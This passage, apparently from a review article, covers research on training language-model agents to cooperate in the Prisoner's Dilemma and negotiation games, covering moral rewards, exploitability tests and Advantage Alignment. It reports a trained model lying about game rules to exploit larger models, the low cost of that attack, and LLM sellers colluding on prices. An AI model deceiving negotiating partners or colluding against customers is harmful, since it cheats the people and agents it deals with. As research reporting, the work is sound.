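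Of the two rewards, the combined reward gives better evidence about whether the models were credited with rewards from later rounds. A model that was would gain by answering a defection with cooperation, because TFT would cooperate in the next round and the cycle of retaliation would end. The models did not do this, which is consistent with their being credited for one round only. Piche and colleagues' selfish learner, which was credited with rewards from later rounds, did learn to cooperate with a partner of this kind.

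The models' actions may still have been credited with rewards from later rounds, and the models may have failed to find the better strategy in 1,000 episodes. But if the simpler explanation is right and there was no such credit, the experiment compares four rewards in a series of single rounds whose prompts mention the previous round, rather than selfishness with morality in a repeated game.

### Replacing a selfish strategy

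Companies may want to correct a model that has already learned to be selfish, so Tennant and colleagues also changed the reward partway through training. The model trained on the Game reward for 500 episodes and then on a moral reward for another 500. They call this "unlearning", meaning that the model gives some principles more priority than before, not that it loses knowledge.

Cooperation rose again after the switch, so the selfish strategy was not permanent. However, cooperation did not reach the level of models trained on a moral reward for all 1,000 episodes. Part of the gap may exist only because the switched models had half as many episodes of moral training. A fairer comparison would be with the purely moral runs at episode 500.

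Recovery from selfishness should also be slow because a model that almost never cooperates rarely produces the moves that the new reward would reinforce. When a model chooses between two moves, the average push that an update gives towards cooperation is proportional to p(1−p)Δ, where p is the current probability of cooperating and Δ is how much more reward cooperating earns on average than defecting. The factor p(1−p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.01, so a model that cooperates 1% of the time starts with updates about 25 times weaker than one that cooperates half the time.

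The Deontological reward has an extra disadvantage against TFT. A model that cooperates 1% of the time faces a partner that also cooperates 1% of the time, and the penalty can apply only after the partner cooperates. The Utilitarian reward favours cooperation by two points in every round, so its average incentive to cooperate is more than sixty times stronger at that cooperation rate. Starting each episode from a random pair of moves would greatly reduce the difference, because the model would often start just after its partner had cooperated. In general, a penalty for betraying cooperators is poorly suited to restoring cooperation once both players have stopped.

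### The case for explicit rewards and its limits

The main advantage of a written rule is that one can calculate which behaviour it rewards and compare this with what the model does. RLHF provides no such standard, because nobody knows exactly what the learned reward favours. Tennant and colleagues hope that explicit rewards will help with goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one. Their Deontological models are a mild example, since they learned something broader than their transparent, one-line rule. An explicit reward therefore makes such a gap easier to notice, but the model's behaviour still has to be tested.

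The method also needs no human raters, because a few lines of code compute the rewards. However, somebody has to describe each new environment in terms the rule can use. Tennant and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and say that the approach could in principle work wherever one can write down a payoff matrix. Few real situations come with one. The Deontological reward does not need payoffs, but it needs a program that can classify each action as cooperating or defecting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the actions are already labelled this way, but in a negotiation over hats, books and balls, it is unclear how large a claim has to be before it counts as a defection.

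The Utilitarian reward requires even more information, because it includes the other player's payoff. In training, the researcher sets both players' payoffs and so knows them. Once the agents have different owners, each owner knows at best its own. An owner who exaggerated its agent's gains would also get more concessions from any agent trained to maximize the total. The same applies to the joint score that Piche and colleagues used to train cooperative agents, which is the same as the Utilitarian reward. The information problem is less serious if researchers use such rewards only in training and the behaviour carries over to settings without them.

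Someone also has to choose the rule. The moral rewards here all discourage exploiting a cooperator, but they differ on how to treat a defector. The Utilitarian reward favours cooperating with it indefinitely, even though the model then gets zero points a round and the defector gets four. The combined reward favours retaliation. The Deontological reward favours neither, so the model's response depends on its earlier habits. Making the rule explicit exposes these moral disagreements but doesn't settle them. Supporters could fairly reply that RLHF involves the same choice, made less visibly through the selection of raters.

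In the position paper *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment*, Tennant et al. (2025) concede that the approach is simple and inflexible and cannot adapt to users with different needs. They propose combining fixed intrinsic rewards with reward models learned from people. The fixed part would provide a foundation that anyone can inspect, and the learned part would adapt the model to individual users' preferences. It will be difficult to decide which part prevails when they conflict. If the learned part can outweigh the fixed one, the foundation is no longer guaranteed, but if it cannot, the system is as inflexible as before wherever the fixed rule applies.

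*MoralReason* (2025) applies a similar approach to written moral dilemmas, with utilitarian and deontological targets. *Beyond single agent safety*, a 2026 funding request by Yves, describes a project to train models with moral rewards on the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and public goods games together. Yves identifies finding one reward that produces cooperation in all of these games as a central problem. This is hard because, as the calculations above show, the behaviour that a fixed penalty or a sum of payoffs favours depends on the numbers in each game. The project has also run into the credit problem, because standard GRPO assigns a single advantage to a whole match of many turns. Yves is testing versions that give credit to each step, or to each step together with what follows it. So far, the cooperation has not carried over to more complex games.

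### Training on worked examples instead

A stated value can be trained into a model without being used as a reward. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) start from a utility function, a formula that says how good each outcome is for an agent. They calculate the best strategy under that formula in many versions of a few simple games, and write examples that contain the reasoning and the answer. They then use supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-4o to reproduce these examples. This training involves no partner or exploration, and it doesn't require working out which move earned which reward.

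One of the games is a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. A strategy consists of three probabilities of cooperating: as first player, in reply to cooperation, and in reply to defection. The examples therefore specify what to do after a defection, which the Deontological reward leaves open. The method's weakness is that someone must solve each game beforehand, which is easy with two moves but hard when a match has many rounds and the other player is learning.

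Lu and colleagues use two kinds of preference. *Homo economicus* cares only about its own payoff. *Homo moralis* balances its own payoff against Kant's principle that one should act as one would want everyone to act. Economists usually express the simplest form of this as a weighted average, in which an agent gives weight 1−κ to the payoff it actually receives and weight κ to the payoff it would receive if the other player made the same choice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used by Tennant and colleagues, cooperating lowers the first payoff by one point and raises the second from 1 to 3, so the agent cooperates when 2κ > 1−κ, or when κ is above one third. In a game where both players have the same options and payoffs, the agent needs to know only its own payoffs, which avoids one difficulty of the Utilitarian reward.

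Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o cooperated more than a player that responds to incentives would, and it reacted little when the payoffs changed. After fine-tuning on a small set of examples, the self-interested and moral versions behaved more consistently with their formulas in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in two other games, one about trust and one about dividing a sum of money. Lu and colleagues then asked both versions about self-driving cars that must choose whom to save. Both preferred to save more lives, but the self-interested version became less willing to buy such a car when its own family might be sacrificed, while the moral version gave the same answer whoever was in the car.

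Another test was a repeated pricing game between two competing sellers. This is a social dilemma for the sellers, who both earn more if both keep prices high, but their cooperation is collusion at the expense of customers. A Utilitarian reward that added up the two sellers' profits would train them to charge the monopoly price. Maximizing total welfare gives a good result only if the total includes the buyers' welfare.

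When the prompt implicitly encouraged collusion, all the agents charged more than the competitive price. The original GPT-4o charged the most, close to the monopoly price, and the moral version charged the least. When the prompt emphasized competition, the self-interested version charged the competitive price and the moral version priced well below it. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that moral preferences may make agents more stable and more inclined to compete.

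However, the result is hard to reconcile with the simplest formula for *homo moralis*. A seller who considers what it would earn if its competitor charged the same price should want a higher price than a purely selfish seller, because both sellers profit when both charge more. Unless the version of the formula used also takes buyers into account, the model seems to have learned a looser idea of morality, perhaps closer to treating customers fairly. As with the Deontological reward, the supervised examples appear to have taught the model something other than the rule they were based on.

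## How cooperative agents are exploited and how this is tested

A reward that makes a model cooperate can also make it easy to exploit, depending on how the model responds to defection. The word "cooperative" can describe an agent that always cooperates, one that cooperates with players who cooperate, or one that plays so that cooperation is the other player's best reply.

An opponent that defects in every round reveals the differences. The table gives average points per round in a long match, calculated from the payoffs in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*. The last column shows what the opponent would have earned by cooperating in every round instead.

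| Agent | Agent with its own copy | Agent against constant defection | Opponent that always defects | Opponent that always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Cooperates after cooperation, and 80% of the time after defection | 3 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 3 |
| Tit-for-tat (TFT) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Cooperates 60% of the time after cooperation, never after defection | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |

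The agent that always cooperates gets nothing and gives the defector the best score in the game. The very forgiving agent never defects on a cooperator, so it is cooperative in the second sense, but it does almost as badly. It retaliates so rarely that the opponent earns more per round by defecting (3.4) than by cooperating (3). TFT loses one point in the opening round and then holds the defector to 1 per round, a third of what the defector could have earned by cooperating.

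The agent in the last row also makes cooperation the best reply, because the other player earns 1.8 points a round by cooperating and 1 by defecting. But the agent earns 3.4 points a round against a player who always cooperates. Game theorists call this kind of strategy extortion. Making cooperation the other player's best reply therefore protects an agent but doesn't ensure that it treats the other player fairly.

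*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) turns similar distinctions into three measures. SelfMatch is an agent's score with a copy of itself. Safety is its score against a defector minus what a defector scores against another defector. IncentC is what a partner earns with the agent by always cooperating minus what it earns by always defecting. In the table, the agent that always cooperates has a Safety of −1 and an IncentC of −1, while TFT has 0 and +2.

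### Training on the joint score

The Utilitarian reward, r₁ + r₂, is the same as the objective that Piche and colleagues call "sum of rewards". Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that training both players on this sum amounts to training a single agent that controls both. That agent never trains against a player with a different aim, so it gets no practice at defending itself.

Adding defectors to the training would probably not help, because this reward is higher for cooperating even with a player who always defects. Retaliation lowers the total payoff immediately and can raise it later only if the opponent responds by cooperating.

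Piche and colleagues measured this exploitation in Trust-and-Split, where the players earn the most together if whoever holds the losing hand leaves all ten coins to the other. Agents trained on the joint score averaged 49.9 points a round when playing copies of themselves, out of a possible average of 50 per player. Against selfish agents, which were trained on their own payoff, they got 17.5 and the selfish agents got 50.6. Two selfish agents get 27.5 each, so the cooperators would have earned more by being selfish too. The selfish agents earned slightly more than the 49.9 they would have got by cooperating, so they had no incentive to change.

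The cooperators scored lower than they had to under the rules of the game. An agent that gives way with a losing hand and claims everything with a winning one should average 25 against a player who always claims everything. If the selfish agents always claimed all ten coins, the two scores imply that the cooperators received only about 3.4 coins with a winning hand, instead of 5. Perhaps they sometimes misjudged who held the winning hand, because they had practised exchanging messages only with copies of themselves.

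### Four ways to test an agent

Self-play is the weakest test of whether an agent can be exploited. It shows whether copies of an agent reach a good outcome together, but an agent that always cooperates and one that plays TFT both earn 3 points a round. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models with at least 32 billion parameters, and no special training for the games, always cooperated with copies of themselves and with one another in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They defected when paired with an 8-billion-parameter model that defected, which their self-play scores did not show they would do.

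Hard-coded opponents are easy to use, and every agent can face exactly the same ones. Affonso used 13 of them in cooperation games, including TFT, a TFT variant that forgives 10% of defections, and "grim trigger", which never cooperates again after one defection. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered language models in a tournament with 240 classical strategies, and they did about as well as the best of these or better. But an agent can average well over 240 opponents and still lose badly to one of them. In Split No-Comm, the other dividing game, a hard-coded defector earned 141.7 points a round against a hard-coded cooperator, which earned 68.3. A player that negotiates in words is difficult to hard-code, so Piche and colleagues had to train the opponents for Trust-and-Split.

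Cross-play tests an agent against players from other training runs, whose behavior nobody specified in advance. The 17.5 points above come from such a test. Piche and colleagues averaged over eight random seeds, but they paired the agents by seed, so an agent trained on the joint score met only itself and agents trained with other objectives. It remains untested whether two separately trained cooperators would understand each other's messages. All the trained agents also started from the same model, Qwen 2.5 7B. More importantly, the selfish agents had learned to play against themselves, so they had no chance to find weaknesses particular to the cooperators, such as a readiness to believe lies. An opponent trained to exploit the cooperators might push their score below 17.5.

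In the strongest of the four tests, researchers freeze the agent and train a new model to maximize its own payoff against the frozen agent. Lerer and Peysakhovich proposed this test to measure how exploitable small neural networks are. The models they trained learned to exploit an agent that always cooperated, and to cooperate with an agent modelled on tit-for-tat.

If the learner succeeds, the weakness is real, but if it fails, it may not have searched long enough. In Piche and colleagues' experiments with two OpenAI models, the learner began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B after roughly 50 training steps and GPT-5 nano after about 150. Researchers who stopped after 100 steps could have concluded that GPT-5 nano was robust.

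None of these tests gives a worst-case guarantee, and it is not obvious what the worst case would be in a social dilemma. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the opponent that earns the most also does the most harm. In a social dilemma, these can be different opponents. For example, the best reply to TFT is to cooperate, which gives TFT 3 points a round, but the most harmful opponent is one that always defects. A learner that maximizes its own payoff will not look for ways to hurt the agent at its own expense. Piche and colleagues say they rely on tests because a worst case is hard to define in such games.

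Over a whole match, TFT provably never falls more than one point below the 1 point a round that constant defection guarantees, because an opponent that has exploited TFT once must cooperate while TFT defects before it can do so again. The proof does not cover a trained language model, which only approximates the rule.

If a model outputs only its move, it should be possible to check a short match exhaustively. A ten-round IPD has 349,525 possible histories at which a player must choose. Researchers could record the model's probability of cooperating at each one, then work backwards from the last round to find the most harmful opponent. Nobody seems to have published such a check. It would not work in Trust-and-Split, where players can send any message.

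All four tests also keep the agent's weights fixed. If an agent continues to learn after release, an opponent may be able to steer what it learns, as Garcia Segura and colleagues did with their learners.

### A small model trained against larger ones

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B with three random seeds on its own payoff in Trust-and-Split against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model. The small model did poorly at first, but then its score rose steadily while GPT-OSS-120B's fell. A single run against GPT-5 nano, which is available only through OpenAI's paid API, followed the same pattern. Both opponents ran at low reasoning effort, which limits how much they think before answering.

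Some of the gain came from lying about the rules. In one kind of exchange, GPT-OSS-120B held rock, the learner held scissors, and both players knew this. The learner claimed that scissors beat rock, that it therefore valued the coins more, and that GPT-OSS-120B should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted. Piche and colleagues note that it used its reasoning for arithmetic and did not consider whether the learner might be deceiving it. GPT-5 nano accepted similar claims.

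The learner gains much less from the lie than its victim loses. If the victim gives up all the coins, a learner with a losing hand gains 10 points, and the victim loses the 100 it would have earned from a cooperative partner. A learner that got every coin in every round would average 55 points, compared with 50 for cooperating, and the victim would get nothing.

This is good evidence that a much smaller model can learn to exploit these two models when they run at low effort, although for GPT-5 nano it rests on one run. It is much weaker evidence about models at high effort. The claim that scissors beat rock is easy to check, so a model that spent more of its reasoning on the other player's message would probably reject it. There is also some evidence that reasoning models tolerate less exploitation. *SODE* (2026) reports that against extortionate opponents, reasoning models ended up close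 to mutual defection, while instruction-tuned models hardly adapted or simply complied. A Llama model tended to keep cooperating, or even cooperate more, after a betrayal.

But those opponents followed set strategies and could not search for better ones. A learner trained against a high-effort model might find a lie that is harder to check, such as one about its own hand, which stays hidden until the round is over. High effort would then help only if the model remembered the lie and retaliated. Nobody seems to have reported training a learner against a high-effort model, or against a newer and larger commercial model, so whether either would resist is unknown.

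A determined attacker could afford this attack. The run against GPT-5 nano took about 56 hours on one graphics processor and cost about $300 in fees. Companies also serve the same model to many customers, so an attacker could practise on it before meeting it in a negotiation that matters.

### The cost of retaliation when moves go wrong

Retaliation protects an agent, but it can do harm when players sometimes make the wrong move or misread each other's moves. Suppose each move has a small chance of being switched to the opposite one. If two players both use TFT, one accidental defection starts a cycle of retaliation, and a second accident can leave them both defecting. However rare the accidents are, all four outcomes become equally common in a long enough match, and the average score falls from 3 to 2.

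A player can limit the damage by forgiving some defections at random. The next table, also calculated from the payoffs, shows what the player gains and loses by doing this. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) uses a flip rate of 10% in some of its tournaments between strategies written by language models.

| Defections forgiven | Two copies, 1% of moves flip | Two copies, 10% of moves flip | Agent against constant defection, no flips | Constant defector, no flips |
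|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (TFT) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 2.83 | 2.29 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 2.96 | 2.67 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| All (always cooperate) | 2.98 | 2.80 | 0 | 4 |

Forgiving half of all defections recovers most of the loss from flipped moves, and a defector still earns less than the 3 points per round it would get by cooperating. Without flips, defecting earns more than cooperating once the agent forgives more than two thirds of defections. The best amount of forgiveness therefore depends on how often moves flip and how many defectors the agent expects to meet. Much of the loss from flips doesn't show up in short matches. With 1% of moves flipping, two TFT players still average about 2.9 points per round over ten rounds, so the loss would be barely visible in the ten-round matches Piche and colleagues use to train their agents.

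Language models can retaliate and then forgive without special training. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes a test in which experimenters made one player defect in round 6 of a game where players compete by choosing quantities. The other player retaliated, then returned to cooperation after a conciliatory move in round 7. A model like GPT-4, which never forgave a defection in an earlier study, would stop cooperating for the rest of the match after one accidental defection.

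There seems to be no published test of how language models trained by reinforcement learning in these games handle noisy moves. The closest evidence is a few example matches from Piche and colleagues. In these, agents trained with Advantage Alignment, their method for teaching reciprocity, retaliate for a round or two and then cooperate again. But the opponent resumes cooperating first, so the matches do not show whether two agents that both retaliate would recover from an accidental defection.

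Misreading a partner's actions can do as much damage as noise. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained small networks on Coins, a game in which two players collect coins on a grid and taking a coin of the other player's colour costs that player two points. Pairs of cooperative agents averaged 68 points. Agents that switched to permanent defection the first time their partner made an unexpected move averaged 2, the same as selfish agents, because even a cooperative partner sometimes takes a different route. Lerer and Peysakhovich's own agent added up how much its partner had gained by departing from cooperation, and punished it for a limited time once the total passed a threshold. Pairs of these agents averaged 63. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but allows more cheating, while harsher punishment deters cheating but makes each false alarm more harmful.

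Defection is harder to punish in games with more than two players. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) studies only two-player games because in them an agent can tell who defected and punish only that opponent. In a public goods game, a player that withholds its contribution to punish one free rider also punishes everyone who contributed, and they may then contribute less.

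## Advantage Alignment for language models

A model trained on its own payoff learns to defect, and a model trained on the joint score cooperates even with players who cheat it. Neither learns to retaliate. Tennant and colleagues' combined reward favours copying the other player's last move, but it works only where a program can identify defections. Advantage Alignment doesn't need defections to be labelled. Each player's reward is still its own payoff, but the learning rule also takes the other player's results into account.

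Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues developed Advantage Alignment for small neural networks (*Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, 2024). Like LOLA, it is a form of opponent shaping, but the computation it needs does not grow with the square of the number of parameters. Piche and colleagues, some of whom worked on the original method, adapted it to language models.

### The extra term in the update

An ordinary policy-gradient update makes a move more or less likely in proportion to its advantage A_t. Advantage Alignment replaces A_t with

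A_t + βγ · B_t · Σ_{k<t} γ^{t−k} A_k.

B_t is the other player's advantage in round t, meaning how much better things turned out for that player than its average in that situation. The sum adds the agent's own advantages from earlier rounds of the match, and γ gives older rounds less weight. β sets the weight of the extra term and is unrelated to the β of the KL penalty.

The sum is positive if the agent has done well so far and negative if it has done badly. Multiplying it by B_t gives four cases:

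| The agent's earlier rounds | Its current move | Effect of the extra term on that move |
|---|---|---|
| Went well | Helps the other player | More likely |
| Went well | Hurts the other player | Less likely |
| Went badly | Helps the other player | Less likely |
| Went badly | Hurts the other player | More likely |

Suppose β = 1 and γ = 0.9, and the agent makes a cooperative move that has an advantage of −0.5 for itself and +3 for the other player. If there was one earlier round, and its advantage for the agent was −2, the sum is 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8. The total is

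−0.5 + 0.9 × 3 × (−1.8) = −5.36,

so the update makes cooperation much less likely in that situation. If the earlier advantage was +2 instead, the total is −0.5 + 4.86 = +4.36, and cooperation becomes more likely. The ordinary update would have used −0.5 in both cases and discouraged cooperation whatever had happened before.

The sum covers the whole match, so good rounds can outweigh a bad one. If the agent's last three advantages were −2, +1 and +1, in that order, the sum is −1.46 + 0.81 + 0.9 = +0.25, and the extra term already slightly favours cooperation again.

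The sum measures how well the agent has done, not how well the other player has behaved. An agent that has just cheated a cooperator also has a positive advantage from that round, so the extra term favours being generous to the player it cheated. Over many matches, the effect of the agent's own earlier moves should average out, leaving the effect of the other player's moves.

Cooperation benefits an agent when the other player responds to how it is treated, but selfish training weakens that response. The extra term strengthens it by pushing the agent towards cooperation after good treatment and towards defection after bad treatment. Once both players respond strongly enough, the ordinary part of the update also starts to favour cooperation. This must be how agents learn to cooperate in the first round, where the extra term is zero because there are no earlier advantages to add up.

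### What the method assumes about the other player

Duque and colleagues derive the term by assuming that the other player chooses its moves by a softmax over its expected returns. In situation s, it makes move b with probability proportional to exp(β·Q(s, b)), where Q is its expected total discounted payoff after that move. With β = 1, a move worth one point more than another is about 2.7 times as likely.

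If this is true, the agent's weights affect what the other player does. The agent cannot change the other player's weights, but it can change what the other player's moves are worth, by how it responds to them later. The derivation goes as follows:

1. The agent's return depends on both players' moves, so its gradient has two parts. One comes from its own move probabilities and is the usual policy gradient. The other comes from the other player's probabilities, which depend on Q.
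2. Making Q larger for a move makes that move more likely. The agent should therefore raise Q for moves that were good for it (A_k > 0) and lower Q for moves that were bad for it.
3. Q for a move in round k depends on how the agent plays in later rounds. A move by the agent in round t raises it in proportion to B_t.
4. The credit for the agent's move in round t is therefore B_t times A_k, discounted and added up over all earlier rounds k.

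Step 2 simplifies the full formula, which multiplies each A_k by one minus the probability of the other player's move in that round. The factor is there because a move that is already almost certain cannot become much more likely. Duque and colleagues leave it out, and they show that keeping it gives LOQA, an earlier method by some of the same researchers. Without it, the agent gets full credit for rewarding a move the other player would have made anyway.

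Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty pushes a language model towards a softmax over the returns of its moves, starting from the original model's odds. This makes the softmax assumption more plausible than it sounds for a model in training, even though the model does not estimate each move's return and then apply a softmax. The assumption is less accurate for a model that has fixed weights and pays little attention to how it is treated.

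Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, argue that this family of methods, including the language-model version, builds in rigid assumptions about how the other player learns, and that these become inconsistent if the other player is also shaping its opponents. This always happens in self-play, because each side assumes that the other simply pursues its own return, while both use Advantage Alignment. The results below suggest that the inconsistency does not stop agents from learning to cooperate, but they provide little evidence about how the method would perform against opponents that learn in some other way.

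Duque and colleagues prove that the extra term is zero at any Nash equilibrium, since every move the players make there has an advantage of zero. They present this as a strength because training will not push agents away from a stable outcome. It is also a limit, because constant mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. If two agents have already settled into it, the extra term cannot get them out, so it has to act while their play still varies.

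### Changes for language models

The original method trains value functions to estimate both players' advantages. Value functions have often been unstable or ineffective in language-model training, so Piche and colleagues use a baseline computed from other matches. They divide each batch into groups of K matches, and all the matches in a group share a random seed for everything that the game itself decides by chance. For match i, the advantage in round t is

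A_t(i) = G_t(i) − (1/(K−1)) · Σ_{j≠i} G_t(j),

where G_t is the discounted sum of the player's rewards from round t to the end. The baseline is the mean return of the other matches in the group, from the same round on. If four matches have returns of 24, 20, 20 and 16, the first has an advantage of 24 − 18.67 = 5.33 and the last has one of −5.33.

The shared seed matters most in games where luck has a large effect on returns. In Trust-and-Split, the hand alone decides whether a cooperative player gets 100 points or none in a round, while greed with a losing hand gains only 5. With a baseline taken over unrelated matches, differences in return would mostly reflect who was dealt better hands. Within a group, every match has the same hands in the same rounds, so the differences come from what the players said and claimed.

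The baseline still does not give exactly the advantage used in the derivation, because after the first round the matches in a group have different histories, so it compares players in different situations. The ordinary update stays correct on average as long as the baseline does not depend on the move being judged. The extra term is more sensitive to the baseline, because it multiplies two of these estimates from one match, and the estimate for an earlier round includes everything that happened afterwards. A move in round 8 that loses the agent points therefore also lowers its estimated advantage for round 3. It is unclear how much this matters in practice.

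The second change is the buffer of past versions of the agent. In half of the matches, Piche and colleagues draw the opponent from this buffer to keep self-play from getting stuck in mutual defection. Each stored LoRA adapter is only about 0.1% of the model's size.

Training also requires both players' rewards, because the update uses B_t. After training, the agent needs no information about the other player's payoffs beyond what the game shows it. The method is therefore usable between agents with different owners, provided the owners do not keep training their agents with it during real interactions.

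Piche and colleagues tried values of 0.5, 1 and 2 for the weight β and chose the smallest that reliably moved training away from greedy play, which was 0.5 for the IPD, 1 for Split No-Comm and 2 for Trust-and-Split. If β is too small, agents become greedy, as they do without the extra term. They also found that when β was too large, agents made their own advantages negative because this increased the product in the extra term. The term rewards an agent with a bad history for hurting its opponent, so a large β can make it worthwhile to have a bad history.

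These values of β can't be compared between games, or with the example above, because the training code first divides the rewards by a constant (5 in the IPD and 100 in the other games). Dividing by 5 makes A_t five times smaller but the product of two advantages 25 times smaller, so in the original points the weight in the IPD is 0.1, not 0.5. With that weight, the cooperative move in the example has a total of −0.99 after the bad round and −0.01 after the good one. If the round before the good one had also been good, with an advantage of +2, the total would rise to +0.42. The extra term that Piche and colleagues used is therefore much smaller than the one in the example, and it outweighs the temptation to defect only after several good rounds.

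Advantage Alignment takes no more computing time than selfish training. With either method, a run on one graphics processor takes about 6 hours for the IPD, 12 for Split No-Comm and 48 for Trust-and-Split.

### Results in the three games

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B with eight random seeds in each game. In the IPD, the agents cooperated with copies of themselves and with a player that always cooperates, and defected against a player that always defects. They scored slightly less than the defector because they cooperated in the first round. In a ten-round match against this defector, an exact tit-for-tat player would average 0.9 points a round and the defector 1.4.

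The next table gives average points per round in the other two games, with the trained agent's score first. In Split No-Comm, the cooperator and the greedy player are hard-coded. In Trust-and-Split, the cooperator is a model trained on the joint score, and the greedy player is a model trained on its own payoff.

| Other player | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the agent | 109.8, 109.8 | 41.6, 41.6 |
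| Unconditional cooperator | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Greedy player | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |

For comparison, two greedy players get 82.5 each in Split No-Comm and 27.5 each in Trust-and-Split, while two perfect cooperators get 127.5 each in the first game and 50 each in the second. When paired with copies of themselves, the agents get most of the gains from cooperation, and a greedy opponent takes very little from them.

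Three measures from Lerer and Peysakhovich, calculated here from these scores, show the difference from an unconditional cooperator more clearly. They are cooperation with a copy (SelfMatch), protection against greed (Safety) and the partner's incentive to cooperate (IncentC).

| | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split No-Comm, Advantage Alignment | 109.8 | −0.5 | +16.2 |
| Split No-Comm, unconditional cooperator | 127.5 | −14.2 | −14.2 |
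| Trust-and-Split, Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | −1.3 | +7.1 |
| Trust-and-Split, trained on joint score | 49.9 | −10.0 | −0.7 |

Advantage Alignment agents give up some of the best outcome in return for protection against exploitation, and they make it in their partner's interest to cooperate. They are a better choice than unconditional cooperators unless one can choose which opponents to meet.

The agents also take advantage of unconditional cooperators, who get less than the agents do in both games. This is not surprising, since nothing in the method leads agents to spare a player who never retaliates, and they did not train against such players. But part of the effect comes from failed runs. In each game, two of the eight seeds ended up greedy, and the averages include them. If these two scored the same against cooperators as the greedy players do, the remaining six would have averaged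 about 131 points to the cooperator's 114 in Split No-Comm, and about 43 each in Trust-and-Split. On this rough estimate, the successful agents exploit cooperators moderately in Split No-Comm and hardly at all in Trust-and-Split.

The self-play scores also average over two kinds of run. If the two greedy seeds scored 82.5 in Split No-Comm and 27.5 in Trust-and-Split, the other six averaged about 119 and 46, or 93% of the maximum in each game. Few agents, then, probably scored close to the reported 41.6 in Trust-and-Split. In the six successful runs, the agents claimed close to ten coins with a winning hand and close to none with a losing one.

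An alternative that needs no training is to ask for reciprocity in the prompt. Piche and colleagues told the untrained model to play tit-for-tat and explained what counted as cooperating and defecting in each game. The model roughly did this in the IPD, but it did not cooperate robustly in the two dividing games. In those games it has to work out from claims and values whether the other player has cheated, and a 7-billion-parameter model may not be good at this. A stronger model might follow the same instruction much better, in which case training would add less.

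In the strongest test of the agents, Piche and colleagues froze the trained agents and trained a new model, on its own payoff only, to play Trust-and-Split against them. The new model learned to cooperate and did not find a way to earn more than its opponent. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 nano failed the same test.

The result is an average over eight seeds, and it can hold only for opponents that were trained successfully, because a learner gains nothing by cooperating with a frozen agent that always claims everything. A more capable learner, or one that trained longer, might also learn to lie successfully. Still, the result is better evidence than a good score against fixed defectors.

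### Which parts of the method matter

Piche and colleagues removed one component at a time and trained each version with three seeds. The table gives the average self-play score and the spread across seeds.

| Version | IPD | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 ± 0.10 | 111.38 ± 16.98 | 41.34 ± 8.12 |
| Without the buffer of past versions | 2.84 ± 0.14 | 82.72 ± 0.17 | 42.12 ± 0.45 |
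| Without the group baseline | 2.96 ± 0.10 | 108.27 ± 17.30 | 26.96 ± 0.96 |
| Without the extra term (β = 0) | 1.0 ± 0.0 | 83.45 ± 2.77 | 29.04 ± 0.92 |

Only the extra term is necessary everywhere. Without it, the method is the selfish training with stored opponents described earlier, which produced greedy agents in every run.

The group baseline makes no difference in the IPD because the game involves no chance, so all matches in a batch count as sharing a seed and the versions with and without the baseline are identical. In Trust-and-Split the baseline is essential. Piche and colleagues report that without it the returns were too noisy to learn from and the model stayed close to its untrained state, so its score of 26.96 is not a sign that it learned to be greedy. Split No-Comm also deals out random values, but the items are worth the same in total to both players in every round. That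 probably makes luck less important, which would explain why the baseline hardly matters there.

The evidence on the buffer is harder to interpret. In Split No-Comm, all three runs without it ended at the greedy score. The full method fails in about a quarter of runs, so if the buffer had no effect, all three runs would fail less than 2% of the time. The buffer therefore very likely helps in that game. In Trust-and-Split, all three runs without the buffer cooperated. With a failure rate of a quarter, that would happen about 42% of the time, so the result doesn't show whether the buffer makes training more reliable there. The full method's large spread suggests that two runs scored near 47 and one near 30, compared with three runs near 42 without the buffer. Three seeds are too few to tell whether successful runs really score higher with the buffer.

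### Failed runs and untested cases

The most obvious weakness is the overall failure rate. In Split No-Comm, two of the eight seeds stayed at the score of constant defection and another fell a little below the best level. In Trust-and-Split, two seeds became greedy, and in the IPD, one was unstable.

Piche and colleagues trace the poor runs to a technical problem. A slightly older copy of the model being trained generates the matches, and the update corrects for the difference between the probabilities the two assign to the text. In the failing runs these probabilities drifted apart, which led to bad updates, and the models began to break the required answer format. The software then had to ask for answers again, so these runs also got fewer updates in the same time. This problem may be a cause of the greed or may have developed alongside it.

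Another possible reason is that the method's extra term fades as play approaches mutual defection, so a run that drifts there early has little to bring it back. Developers can at least spot such runs easily from an agent's score when it plays a copy of itself, and can discard them, though this takes more computing time. The method had shown signs of instability before. In one of their games, Duque and colleagues had to use the best version saved during training instead of the last.

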